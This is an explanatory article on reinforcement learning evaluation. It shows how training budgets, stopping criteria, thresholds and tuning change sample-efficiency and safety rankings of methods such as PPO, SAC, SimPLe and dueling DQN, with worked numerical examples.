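# Stopping criteria and training budgets in sample-efficiency and safety comparisons of reinforcement learning methods

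## What is a training run, and how is learning speed read from it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward, without anyone showing it the right action. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to play Go and StarCraft and to control robots.

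A paper that introduces a new learning method usually ranks it against older ones, for example by how fast it learned or how many accidents it caused during training. The ranking depends on when the researchers stopped training. Some teams give every method the same amount of experience. Others stop each run once the program performs well enough, and abandon runs that take too long. The rule that ends a run is its stopping criterion. The experience, computation, time or human feedback that a method may use in one run is its training budget. Two teams that start from the same data but apply different stopping criteria can reach different conclusions about which method is best.

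### From a single step to a learning curve

The learning program is called the agent, and what it acts on is called the environment. The environment is usually a simulator, such as a maze, a video game, or a physics model of a robot. In each step, the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward. The agent learns by changing its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions.

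Most tasks come in episodes. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to an ending or a time limit, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it. For an episode of $T$ steps, Narvekar, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, write the return as

$$G = R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_T$$

where $R_i$ is the reward after step $i$. The agent's goal is a policy with the highest expected return, meaning the average over all the chance events in the task. Many researchers also discount the return: they multiply each reward by a number slightly below 1 for every step of delay, so that a reward now counts for more than the same reward later.

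A training run is the history of one agent from its untrained policy to the moment the researcher stops it. Plotting the agent's performance against the experience used so far gives the learning curve. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) shows one for an agent in a small maze, where the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal and the discount is 0.99 per step. The curve starts just below 0.2 because the agent happened to reach the goal in under 200 steps. It then lies flat at zero for a while because the next episode took so long that discounting reduced the reward to almost nothing. By the end, the agent reliably reaches the goal in 15 to 17 steps and the return hovers between 0.84 and 0.86, which is close to the best possible.

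Two runs of the same method can look quite different. The starting weights of a neural network are random, and so are many of the agent's early actions and often the environment itself. A seed is the number that fixes this randomness, and researchers repeat an experiment with several seeds to find out how much of a result was luck. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 agents with DQN, a well-known method based on a neural network, on a task called Mountain Car. After 100,000 steps the mean return was about −425, but few agents scored near it. Most scored around −450 and a minority around −250. Patterson and colleagues conclude that five runs are almost never enough for a strong claim, and that even thirty can be too few when the results are badly skewed.

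Researchers must also choose whether the horizontal axis counts steps or episodes. Patterson and colleagues give the example of one agent that spends 9,999 steps of its first episode exploring a maze thoroughly and another that finds the goal in 100 steps. By the second episode, the explorer may already have a nearly optimal policy, so it looks like a much faster learner when performance is plotted against episodes, though the difference may almost disappear when it is plotted against steps. They recommend using steps, which guarantees that every agent has had the same number of samples at each point on the curve.

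### Adding safety

Reward alone is a poor way to describe a task with dangers in it. A designer could subtract a penalty for every collision, but Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that there is no way to check the size of the penalty before training. If it is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour. If it is too large, the agent may learn nothing at all. Their alternative, now common, is to record unsafe events in a separate signal, the cost, and to put a ceiling on it. The result is a constrained problem:

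$$\max_{\pi} \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, $J_r(\pi)$ its expected return, $J_c(\pi)$ its expected total cost per episode, and $d$ the cost limit. A task may have several costs, each with its own limit. The limit applies to an average, so with $d = 25$, a policy whose expected cost is 20 counts as safe even if one episode in ten costs 100.

The formula also does not specify which policies must satisfy the constraint. An agent goes through many policies during training, and the constraint might apply to all of them or only to the last.

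Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) judge methods mainly by their finished policies in *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning. They train each method for 500 million steps on ten seeds, run the final policy for 128 episodes, and call it safe if its average cost per episode stays below 25. They analyze violations during training separately. Even among finished policies, a method that is safe more often can have the highest reward less often. Over eight tasks at three difficulty levels, PPO-Lagrangian was safe in 96% of cases but had the highest reward among the safe methods in only 2 of 24. Another method, P3O, was safe in 71% and had the highest reward in 8.

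Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, ask for more. If $\pi_n$ is the policy the agent uses in episode $n$, they require

$$J_c(\pi_n) \le d \quad \text{for every } n$$

so that the limit holds from the first episode on. Many existing algorithms, they note, satisfy the constraint only once learning has converged and may break it on the way there. Their own guarantee has a price: the researcher must already know enough about the environment to supply at least one safe policy at the start.

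Which requirement makes sense depends mostly on where the training happens. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which presents a method for tasks that tolerate no unsafe events, uses the weaker one. It considers only the policy that will be deployed, assuming that training takes place in a simulator or some other setting where accidents do no harm. That assumption seems reasonable for a simulated robot but would be odd for one that learns among people. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) release gives the example of a self-driving car that should learn to avoid accidents without having to experience them. Ray and colleagues, who built Safety Gym, therefore report each method's final return, whether its final policy meets the cost limits, and its average cost over all of training.

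### Two cuts through the curve

Sample efficiency means how little experience a method needs to reach a given performance, or how well it performs after a given amount of experience. Each measure corresponds to a way of drawing a line across a plot of learning curves. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, describe both ways for numerical optimisers, programs that search for the lowest value of a function, but the same lines can be drawn for reinforcement learning methods.

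To compare methods at a fixed budget, a researcher makes a vertical cut through the learning curves, picking a point on the horizontal axis, perhaps one million steps, and reading off how well each method performs there. A horizontal cut fixes the performance instead. The researcher chooses the threshold at which a run counts as successful and reads off how much experience each method had used when its curve first reached it.

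Hansen and colleagues prefer the horizontal cut because it allows statements such as "A is seven times faster than B". A vertical cut gives a difference in score, and nobody can say in general how much harder it is to score twice as well. This is a good argument, but "seven times faster" holds only for the threshold used.

To turn the cuts into formulas, suppose the researcher measures performance at checkpoints $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_K$ during training and obtains the scores $m_1, \dots, m_K$. Final performance is the vertical cut at the end of the run:

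$$\text{final performance} = m_K$$

Time to threshold is the horizontal cut at the threshold $\tau$:

$$T_\tau = \min\{\, t_k : m_k \ge \tau \,\}$$

"Time" can mean steps, episodes, processor time or hours on the clock, so a paper has to give the unit. The area under the curve uses every checkpoint instead of one. It adds up the strips between neighbouring checkpoints, treating each as a trapezoid:

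$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{k=2}^{K} (t_k - t_{k-1})\,(m_{k-1} + m_k)$$

A small worked case from Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, shows all of these on one curve. The score is a measure of service quality in a communication network, taken every 100,000 steps:

| Steps | 0 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

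A vertical cut at 200,000 steps gives 0.77, and final performance is 0.87. With a threshold of 0.85, time to threshold is 400,000 steps, the first checkpoint at or above the threshold. The curve presumably crossed it earlier, between two checkpoints. *Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* (2026), a paper on training robot policies, estimates the crossing by drawing a straight line between the two neighbouring checkpoints, which here would give about 333,000 steps, a sixth fewer.

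The area under Bista's curve is 286,500, which is hard to interpret on its own. Dividing it by the run's 400,000 steps gives the average score over training, 0.716. *AltNet* (2025) reports areas as averages and notes that this doesn't change the ranking of methods, because all its runs have the same length. When run lengths differ, the ranking can change. A longer run tends to have a larger raw area, provided scores are positive, while the average is higher for a run that spent a larger share of its time at a high score.

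*Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009), a survey of methods that reuse knowledge from one task in another, describes a weakness in each of the three measures. Final performance does not show how fast a method learned, since two methods can end at the same level after very different amounts of experience, and it is often hard to tell whether a curve has stopped rising. Time to threshold depends on a threshold that may be arbitrary. The area under the curve depends on the length of the run. A method that quickly reaches a good level has the larger area in a short run, but a slower method that settles slightly higher will overtake it if training goes on long enough. Taylor and Stone doubt that a single overall ranking is possible and suggest reporting several measures, because the ranking of methods can change from one measure to another.

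### Three limits with similar names

"We stopped at 1,000" can mean at least three things in a paper on reinforcement learning.

The length of a training run may refer to its budget. In *CRAX*, every run lasts 500 million steps, whether the agent masters the task early or not at all.

A step limit may refer to an episode cutoff, the maximum number of steps in one episode. Agents can get stuck, for example in the corner of a maze, and without a cutoff the episode might never end. When the agent reaches the cutoff, the software returns it to a starting state and the training run continues. One widely used version of Mountain Car has a cutoff of 200 steps, so a training budget of 100,000 steps covers at least 500 episodes. If the budget is a number of steps, the run ends on schedule even without a cutoff, although a stuck agent could use up the entire budget in one episode. If the budget is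 a number of episodes, a run with a bad agent and no cutoff may take a very long time.

The third possibility is a cap, which applies to runs that aim at a threshold. Such a run ends when the agent reaches the threshold, but the researcher stops it at the cap if the agent has not succeeded by then. A run stopped this way is called a censored run, and the researcher knows only that its time to threshold is larger than the cap.

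The budget and the cap are often the same. A researcher can train every agent for the full budget and then look up when each curve crossed the threshold, with the budget acting as the cap for agents that never crossed it. This gives the same times to threshold as ending each run on success, but the amount of training and the number of accidents differ.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a researcher trains two methods, A and B, on the same task with five seeds each. The threshold is the same for both, and the cap is 1,000 episodes.

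| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 1, episodes to threshold | 200 | 600 |
| Seed 2, episodes to threshold | 250 | 650 |
| Seed 3, episodes to threshold | 300 | 700 |
| Seed 4, episodes to threshold | not reached by 1,000 | 750 |
| Seed 5, episodes to threshold | not reached by 1,000 | 800 |
| Violations per episode | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A violation is a single unsafe event, such as a collision. Violation rates are constant throughout training, before and after an agent reaches the threshold, and across successful and unsuccessful runs. Real agents are rarely so regular, and five seeds would be too few for a real claim, but these simplifications keep the arithmetic easy. The table counts episodes, so a count in steps could look different if A's episodes were much longer than B's.

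A's slowest successful run took 300 episodes, half as many as B's fastest, but A failed on two of five seeds and B never failed. B takes 700 episodes on average to reach the threshold. A's average can't be computed without deciding how to count its two censored runs. It is also unclear which method is safer. A has twice as many violations per episode, but some of its runs take only a third as many episodes as B's, and the total violations depend on when counting stops.

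## How is a fixed training budget chosen, and must every method get the same one?

The cap of 1,000 episodes in the invented example is just a round number. Researchers chose many real budgets for practical reasons, though the numbers often look just as arbitrary. They reused the number from an earlier paper so that they could compare results with it, or settled on what their computers could manage.

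### Where the usual numbers came from

The best-known budget comes from Atari video games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which made the games a standard test for learning agents, set its budget at 5,000 episodes for training, followed by 500 for evaluation with learning switched off. As in the maze, agents given the same number of episodes can get different amounts of experience. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) points out that good players survive longer in many games, so agents that learn early get more practice, which may exaggerate their lead. The original rules capped an episode at 18,000 frames (single images of the game), or five minutes of play. Over 5,000 episodes, an agent that always lasted the full five minutes would train on 90 million frames, while one that always died after 30 seconds would train on 9 million.

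Counting frames has since become more common, and the usual Atari budget is 200 million, or about 38 days of play at normal speed. Researchers use this budget so they can compare their results with those of the 2015 DQN paper, which used it too. That is a good reason to keep the number, but it doesn't explain why it was chosen originally. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* recommends also reporting scores at 10, 50 and 100 million frames, so that teams with less computing power can stop early and still compare their results with others'.

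Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, started from the human player instead. People can learn these games in minutes, while the best programs needed the equivalent of weeks, so they limited their agent, SimPLe, to about two hours of play. The budget is usually quoted as 100,000 steps. SimPLe collected 6,400 steps at the start and another 6,400 in each of 15 rounds of training, and it repeated every action for four frames. At 60 frames per second, this gives

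$$16 \times 6{,}400 = 102{,}400 \text{ steps}, \qquad 102{,}400 \times 4 = 409{,}600 \text{ frames} \approx 114 \text{ minutes}$$

The 200-million-frame budget is therefore 488 times as large, and mistaking the 100,000 steps for frames introduces an error of a factor of four. Kaiser and colleagues have a better scientific reason for their budget than most, since they ask whether a program can learn in roughly the time a person needs. People have some advantage in this comparison because they already know that balls roll and planes fly. The comparison also determines only the rough size of the budget. SimPLe did almost as well with 50,000 steps, and poorly with 20,000.

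*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, trains agents for 200 million steps. The paper calls this number arbitrary but justifies it by the Atari precedent and by the training time of about 24 hours per game on a graphics processor (GPU), which seemed practical. However, the Atari budget is 200 million frames, which is only 50 million steps for an agent that acts on every fourth frame.

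A later Procgen competition, described in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021), had a much smaller budget of 8 million steps and two hours on one GPU per run. The paper takes the 8 million from MineRL, an earlier competition that it credits with showing that a step limit encourages methods that do well on little experience. This supports having a limit, but it would apply equally to 5 million or 12 million steps.

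They kept the same limit in a second track, which tested how well agents coped with levels they had not seen in training, citing only "operational reasons". An agent could therefore do badly in this track simply by learning slowly. One of Procgen's creators said on the competition's forum that with unlimited computing power they would have preferred to train every agent until it stopped improving. Another contributor defended the limit as fair because one team in an earlier contest had trained for billions of steps, which competitors without a large machine could not match.

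In simulated robot control, budgets of about 1 million steps are common. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) train methods derived from the SAC algorithm for 1 million steps and methods derived from the PPO algorithm for 2 million. They justify these budgets by common practice, citing a 2020 paper by Raffin and Stulp, and by some arguments of their own.

Experiments on Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks with a cost signal, often run for 10 million steps, while Tomilin and colleagues use 500 million on CRAX. Faster simulation is a major reason for the fifty-fold increase. They found that Safety-Gymnasium levels off at between 3,000 and 20,000 steps per second, so 10 million steps take between eight minutes and an hour to simulate. One of their PPO runs completed 500 million steps in 13 minutes. Because they could train for longer, they also made most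 of the tasks they borrowed from Safety-Gymnasium harder, so the larger budget does not amount to fifty times as much practice at the same tasks.

### Fitting the length to the question

Patterson and colleagues advise researchers to choose a budget that suits their question rather than inherit one. A short run measures early learning. A longer one shows whether the agent can get close to the best possible performance with a reasonable amount of experience. A very long run can also show whether the agent stays there, since some agents reach a high score and then lose it.

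How many steps count as "short" depends on the task and the method, and the learning curve is the best guide. If the curve is still rising when the run ends, the results probably reflect early learning, and if it has been flat for a long time, final performance. Patterson and colleagues suggest training long enough to see where the curve levels off. A researcher who cares about early learning can then report scores from an earlier point.

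Choosing a budget is harder with two methods than with one, because they can be at different stages of learning when the budget runs out. In the invented example, after 500 episodes three of A's runs have been above the threshold for at least 200 episodes, while none of B's runs has reached it. A comparison at that point is between A's later performance and B's early learning. It fairly shows which method does better with 500 episodes, but it is a poor guide to which one eventually performs better.

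### Steps, updates, hours and labels

Steps measure experience, so they are a natural unit when experience is scarce, as with a real robot. But they indicate little about how much computation the agent does per step. PPO is an on-policy method, which learns from the experience its current policy has just collected and then discards it. SAC is off-policy, so it stores experience and learns from it repeatedly.

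Tomilin and colleagues gave both 500 million steps, but noted that equal steps do not guarantee equal amounts of learning. They therefore also fixed how often SAC reuses its experience. Their version of SAC collects one step from each of 2,048 copies of the environment, then makes 32 updates to its neural networks, each using 1,024 stored steps. On average, it uses every step

$$\frac{32 \times 1{,}024}{2{,}048} = 16 \text{ times}$$

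The replay ratio is as much a part of the budget as the step count. SAC took 41 minutes on a task where PPO took 13.

Among safe reinforcement learning methods, the differences in time can be just as large. *PIGDreamer* (2025) reports average training times of 17.7 to 48.05 hours for six methods over the same 2 million iterations. If each method had instead been given 17.7 hours, the slowest would have completed little more than a third of its training. Hours are the right unit for someone who pays for computing, but they depend on the hardware and the quality of the code. For example, PPO is fast on CRAX partly because the simulator runs whole batches of experience on the GPU, which suits on-policy methods particularly well.

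Offline reinforcement learning methods train on a fixed set of recorded experience without taking steps in the environment, so researchers usually measure their training budgets in gradient updates, which are small corrections to the agent's networks. Chen and colleagues give nine of their twelve offline methods 1 million updates. The amount of data per update also varies: most of the methods use 256 recorded steps, but RFQI uses 1,000 and makes 500,000 updates. It therefore processes 500 million recorded steps, almost twice the 256 million that a method processes in 1 million updates of 256 steps.

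Human feedback may be the most expensive unit of a training budget. In *CANDERE-COACH*, Li, Das and Taylor (2024) study agents that learn from a teacher who labels single actions as good or bad, sometimes wrongly. Their budget is the largest number of labels an agent may receive, and they made it large enough for an agent to solve the task when all the labels are correct. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, an existing method, Deep COACH, came very close to the maximum return with 1,000 correct labels but not with 750, so they chose 1,000. For Lunar Lander, a harder task about landing a spacecraft, they used 5,000.

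It is sensible to choose a budget large enough for the agent to learn from perfect labels, because otherwise its failure with wrong labels might have another cause. Too large a budget would also have spoiled the experiment. With unlimited feedback, Deep COACH eventually learned Cart Pole even when 40% of the labels were wrong, which would have left a new method much less to improve on. The results therefore apply to a teacher who makes mistakes and has limited time.

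### When methods get different budgets

Chen and colleagues justify giving PPO twice as many steps as SAC mainly by arguing that PPO learns less from each step, so it needs more of them to reach a comparable stage of training. Their learning curves show PPO still improving during its second million steps. They add that PPO's training took less time even with the extra steps. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, 2 million steps of PPO took 0.80 hours on average, while 1 million steps of SAC took 1.60 hours.

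Giving PPO a larger budget seems reasonable in a study of how trained policies cope when gravity, friction or the sensors change, because a half-trained PPO policy would be a poor subject for that. But the same budgets would be useless for ranking PPO and SAC by sample efficiency, because the extra training offsets PPO's need for more samples, which the ranking should measure.

The evidence is also one-sided. The curves show that PPO gains from a second million steps, but to show that SAC does not need one, Chen and colleagues would have to train SAC for 2 million as well. Nor do the training times lead to a ratio of two to one. If PPO keeps up its pace, equal time on Walker2d would give it about 4 million steps:

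| Rule | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | 1 million (1.60 hours) | 1 million (0.40 hours) |
| Chen and colleagues' budgets | 1 million (1.60 hours) | 2 million (0.80 hours) |
| Equal time | 1 million (1.60 hours) | about 4 million (1.60 hours) |

These budgets reflect a judgement, backed by precedent, about when each method has had enough training. They equalize neither experience nor computation. Reporting PPO's score at 1 million steps as well as at 2 million would take very little extra work, since the run passes that point anyway, and would let readers compare the methods at equal steps.

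Another of their pairings is harder to defend. ATLA, which trains a PPO agent against an opponent that distorts what the agent observes, gets about 5 million steps, while plain PPO gets 2 million. PPO's need for experience can't explain the difference, since both methods use PPO. Chen and colleagues kept ATLA's official settings and note that the original ATLA paper made the same comparison. This makes the earlier result easier to reproduce, but if ATLA proves more robust than PPO, the comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from the opponent and how much from the roughly 3 million extra steps. They avoid this problem on two more advanced robot tasks, where they compare five PPO-based methods and match the main training experience exactly, at 147,456,000 steps for a humanoid robot and 157,286,400 for a robot arm that opens a drawer.

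Unequal budgets can also distort a safety comparison. Suppose the researcher in the invented example decides that B learns slowly and gives it 1,000 episodes per run, but gives A only 500. Every run uses its whole budget, and A still succeeds on three seeds and B on five, as they would with 1,000 episodes each. A now has 0.2 × 500 = 100 violations per run and B has 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, so a table of totals would make them look equally safe although A has twice as many violations per episode.

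Unequal budgets are most tempting when one of the methods is model-based. A model-based agent learns a world model, which predicts what the environment will do next, and practises inside it. It often needs far fewer real steps than a model-free agent, which learns without such a model. If it wins even with a shorter run, that is good evidence of sample efficiency. Kaiser and colleagues measured how many steps model-free methods needed to match the score that SimPLe, a model-based method, reached at 100,000 steps. In some games PPO needed 10 million. Safety comparisons between runs of different lengths are less clear, because a longer run leaves more time for accidents but also more time to learn how to avoid them.

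*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (2022) reports that LAMBDA, a safe model-based method, beats the Safety Gym baselines on both sample efficiency and safety. Evaluating such a claim requires knowing how many steps each method was trained for. Published algorithms don't always specify this. The main training loop in *SafeDreamer* (2023), another safe model-based method, runs "while not converged", so whoever runs it decides how long to train.

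Some later work gives every method the same budget. *PIGDreamer* uses 2 million iterations for each, and *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) compares model-based and model-free methods after 5 million steps each. In the second comparison, CVPO (a model-free off-policy method) did better than the on-policy methods. By Chen and colleagues' reasoning, the on-policy methods should have had more training. But if the question is which method learns most from 5 million steps, needing more training is a valid reason to rank them lower. Sometimes a larger budget would not help. The *SafeDreamer* method could not start collecting data on a task with a four-legged robot, because it needs episodes of more than 16 steps and the robot's episodes could end sooner.

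### What the stated budget leaves out

Researchers may give every method 1 million steps and still put much more training into one of them, most commonly through tuning. Almost every method has hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the size of each update. Patterson and colleagues point out that trying $H$ settings with $N$ runs each takes $N \times H$ runs. With 20 settings, ten runs of each and 1 million steps per run, the researcher has used 200 million steps before the reported experiment begins. Trying more settings also inflates the best score, even if all the settings are equally good, because one of them will have had lucky seeds. A method that gets more tuning than the others therefore has two advantages that don't appear in its step count.

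Tuning can change results enough to decide a comparison. Kaiser and colleagues put considerable effort into tuning Rainbow, a successor of DQN, for runs of 1 million steps, but compared it with SimPLe at 100,000 steps. SimPLe won on almost every game. Other researchers later retuned Rainbow for short runs, and Kaiser and colleagues report that the retuned versions matched SimPLe, winning 13 of 26 games. On one CRAX task, Tomilin and colleagues changed a single PPO setting and raised the rewards of three safe methods from a range of 25 to 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of a method that had been beating them.

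Demonstrations and recorded data also take training or expertise to produce. The offline methods in *RobustRLlib* take no steps of their own, but their Lunar Lander data came from SAC agents that had trained for 1.5 million steps. The safe starting policy that Vignola and colleagues require must also come from an engineer's knowledge or earlier training. Li, Das and Taylor pretrain part of their method on a small set of correct labels, up to 150 for Lunar Lander, on top of the 5,000 in the budget. To keep the comparison fair, they give the rival methods the same number of correct labels. However, their teacher was a program, which for Lunar Lander had trained for 1 million steps. Those steps don't matter in a study where the program stands in for a person, but they would if someone proposed the whole arrangement as a sample-efficient way to train agents.

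With a curriculum, in which the agent practises on easier tasks first, the researcher must decide whether training on the easier tasks counts toward the budget. Leaving it out makes sense if the agent has already learned those tasks for some other purpose. Otherwise, the curriculum method gets extra training that isn't counted. Tomilin and colleagues count it. They divide the budget of 500 million steps equally among three levels of difficulty, so the hardest gets about 167 million. When they start instead from a policy trained without regard for safety, they count that earlier training too, and the safe method gets only the remaining half of the budget.

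Experience from a world model is often the largest omission. SimPLe trained its policy inside the model in 15 rounds. Twelve of them used 800,000 simulated steps each, two used twice as many, and the last used three times as many, which adds up to 15.2 million. For a single game, the spending looks like this:

| | Amount | Counted in the 100,000-step budget? |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the real game | 102,400 | Yes |
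| Simulated steps in the world model | 15,200,000 | No |
| Training steps for the world model itself | 255,000 | No |

SimPLe's agent took about 148 simulated steps for every step in the real game. Kaiser and colleagues report these numbers, and leaving the simulated steps out of the budget is reasonable if the aim is to save real experience. Simulated accidents also don't hurt anyone, and *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* raises the possibility that LAMBDA, with some prior knowledge about what is unsafe, could learn a safe policy entirely from simulated experience. But simulated steps still require computation. Kaiser and colleagues list the time and computing power needed to train inside the model among SimPLe's limitations, and a ranking by training hours could look quite different from their ranking by steps.

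## Does the size of the budget change which method wins?

In the invented example, the size of the budget changes which method wins. The table shows how many of each method's five runs reached the threshold within the budget.

| Budget per run (episodes) | 300 | 500 | 700 | 750 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Method B | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A researcher would choose A with a budget of 500 episodes per run and B with a budget of 750. The two methods are tied at 700.

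The learning curves of real methods also cross, often because some methods build in stronger assumptions than others. A method with strong assumptions has less to learn from experience, so it improves early. If those assumptions are only roughly right, they also limit its final performance, and its curve levels off. A more flexible method has more to learn, so it improves slowly at first but may end up performing better.

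SimPLe, a model-based Atari agent from 2019, uses a learned model as a substitute for the game. At 100,000 steps, it beat PPO on nearly every game. When Kaiser and colleagues tried budgets of up to 1 million steps, SimPLe's scores rose until about 500,000 steps, but by then PPO had caught up. They note that model-based methods commonly start faster than model-free ones but reach a lower final level.

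"Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari" also took policies that SimPLe had trained for 100,000 steps and continued training them with PPO. The head start helped, but final performance was lower, probably because the policies had almost stopped trying new actions. SimPLe was designed to perform best at 100,000 steps, and exploring shortly before that point does little to improve the result there.

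SimPLe is therefore more sample-efficient than PPO at 100,000 steps but not at 500,000. The point at which PPO catches up isn't fixed either. Kaiser and colleagues suspected that more computation would help SimPLe even more at larger budgets, in which case PPO would catch up later.

### Why a simpler method can win when data is scarce

In *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, Korkmaz (2026) argues that much of the work on the 100,000-step Atari benchmark rests on an unstated assumption that the best method at 200 million frames is also the best at 100,000 steps. Researchers therefore used that method as the baseline to beat. Korkmaz disputes the assumption with a theorem and experiments.

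The theorem is about a much simpler setting than Atari. Every episode has the same number of steps, there is no discounting, and the agent estimates the value of an action as a weighted sum of $d$ features. The measure is regret, the total return an agent has missed over $K$ episodes compared with the best possible policy. Korkmaz starts from a 2020 result by Zanette and colleagues on the regret that the best algorithm can guarantee. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the length of an episode, it is

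$$\text{regret} \approx d\sqrt{K} + \sqrt{d}\, I K$$

The first term comes from estimating $d$ weights from data. The second comes from $I$, the inherent Bellman error, which measures how far weighted sums of these features are from fitting the true values. More data doesn't remove this error, so it recurs in every episode, and the second term grows in proportion to $K$ while the first grows only with the square root of $K$.

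Suppose a simple model has 4 features and an error of 0.05, and a richer model has 16 features and an error of 0.0025.

| Episodes | Regret of the simple model | Regret of the richer model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 400 + 1,000 = 1,400 | 1,600 + 100 = 1,700 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,000 + 100,000 = 104,000 | 16,000 + 10,000 = 26,000 |

The simple model is ahead at 10,000 episodes because it has fewer weights to learn. By 1 million episodes the richer model is ahead, because the simple model has lost far more reward through its poor fit than the richer model lost while learning.

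Korkmaz proves that such reversals exist for models of any size. For a rich model with many features and a small error, one can find a simpler model with a larger error, along with a low budget and a high budget. Below the low budget, the lowest worst-case regret that any algorithm can achieve is smaller on the simple model's family of tasks than on the rich model's family. Above the high budget, it is smaller on the rich model's family.

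This worst-case result compares the hardest tasks in two families, so it does not predict that two particular methods will swap places on a particular game. It also assumes linear models, whereas Atari agents use neural networks. Regret adds up all the reward the agent has missed since the first episode, so it is closer to the area under the learning curve than to final performance. With the invented numbers, a researcher who scores the current policy would see the richer model take the lead at about episode 4,400, while one who scores total regret would not see this until about episode 17,800.

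The theorem does explain why nobody should assume that rankings carry over. Whether they carry over in practice is a question for experiments.

### Atari methods at 100,000 steps

Korkmaz trained seven methods on the 26 games of the 100,000-step benchmark. All seven learn the value of each action and choose the highest. DQN is the oldest. Double-Q corrects DQN's overestimation of values, and prioritised replay makes the agent learn more often from surprising experience. The dueling method, from 2016, separately estimates how good the situation is and how much better each action is than the others. C51, QRDQN and IQN learn the whole distribution of possible returns, while the other four learn only the average. This makes the three distributional methods richer models in the sense of the theorem.

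The scores are human-normalised, so that 0 means no better than random play and 1 means as good as a person:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

| Method | Median over games | Mean over games | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling | 0.230 | 0.292 | 0.076 |
| C51 | 0.094 | 0.311 | 0.027 |
| Double-Q | 0.092 | 0.317 | 0.034 |
| Prioritised replay | 0.084 | 0.279 | 0.027 |
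| QRDQN | 0.082 | 0.217 | 0.019 |
| IQN | 0.053 | 0.205 | 0.009 |
| DQN | 0.048 | 0.154 | 0.003 |

Dueling has the highest median score, more than twice that of C51 and more than four times that of IQN. Korkmaz concludes that this simple method is significantly better than the more complex ones when data is limited, and that researchers who left it out of their comparisons drew wrong conclusions.

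But Double-Q and C51 both have higher mean scores than dueling in the same table. The gaps are about as large as the uncertainty in the scores, so no method clearly wins on the mean. C51's high mean and low median suggest that it did very well on a few games and badly on most. Dueling was more even, and it leads at the 20th percentile, which reflects the games where a method scores worst. So the finding that dueling is the best method at 100,000 steps depends on giving more weight to the typical game than to the average score.

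The more general claim has better support. On all three measures, C51 beat QRDQN, QRDQN beat IQN, and dueling also beat IQN. Researchers introduced C51, QRDQN and IQN in that order, so each newer method did worse than the one before it. Good results at 200 million frames were clearly a poor guide here. Simplicity doesn't explain the whole ranking, though, because DQN learns only averages and came last on every measure.

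Korkmaz also offers a theoretical reason for the trouble with distributions. If two actions differ in average value by $\epsilon$, an error of size $\epsilon$ in the learned distribution can put them in the wrong order. C51 describes a distribution with a fixed number $k$ of possible returns, and it needs about $k/\epsilon^2$ samples to learn the distribution that accurately. However, an agent may get the shape of a distribution wrong and still have the average about right, so an error of that size doesn't always reverse the order, and the argument doesn't establish how often it does.

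The practical damage is clearest with DrQ, which trains on slightly altered copies of the game's images. The DrQ paper reported a gain of 82% over Data-Efficient Rainbow (DER) and 35% over another retuned version of Rainbow. Rainbow learns distributions, as C51 does. DrQ is built on the dueling method, but its paper did not compare the two. Korkmaz did, and found a gain of 11%. A later re-implementation of DrQ, tested with a different number of seeds, scored lower than the original, and dueling beat the re-implementation by 15%. Most of the 82% therefore came from the choice of baseline, and the gain from the altered images is too small to separate from differences between implementations.

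The hyperparameters and the choice of games both matter for the rest of the ranking. Korkmaz gave every method the hyperparameters from the DrQ paper. This is right for comparing DrQ with dueling, but because DrQ is built on dueling, those settings may suit dueling better than C51 or IQN. Kaiser and colleagues picked the 26 games on which SimPLe or Rainbow did better than random play within 100,000 steps, so good performance on the other Atari games doesn't count. Korkmaz considers this selection another bias in the benchmark.

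### Settings tuned for one budget

Researchers usually tune a method's hyperparameters at one budget. If the best settings are different at another budget, a ranking can change simply because one method is running with the wrong settings.

Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, tested this on the same 26 games. They varied 12 hyperparameters of two agents designed for short runs, DER and a variant of DrQ, and trained them for 100,000 steps and for 10 million steps (40 million frames). With five seeds for each setting, the study took about 108,000 runs.

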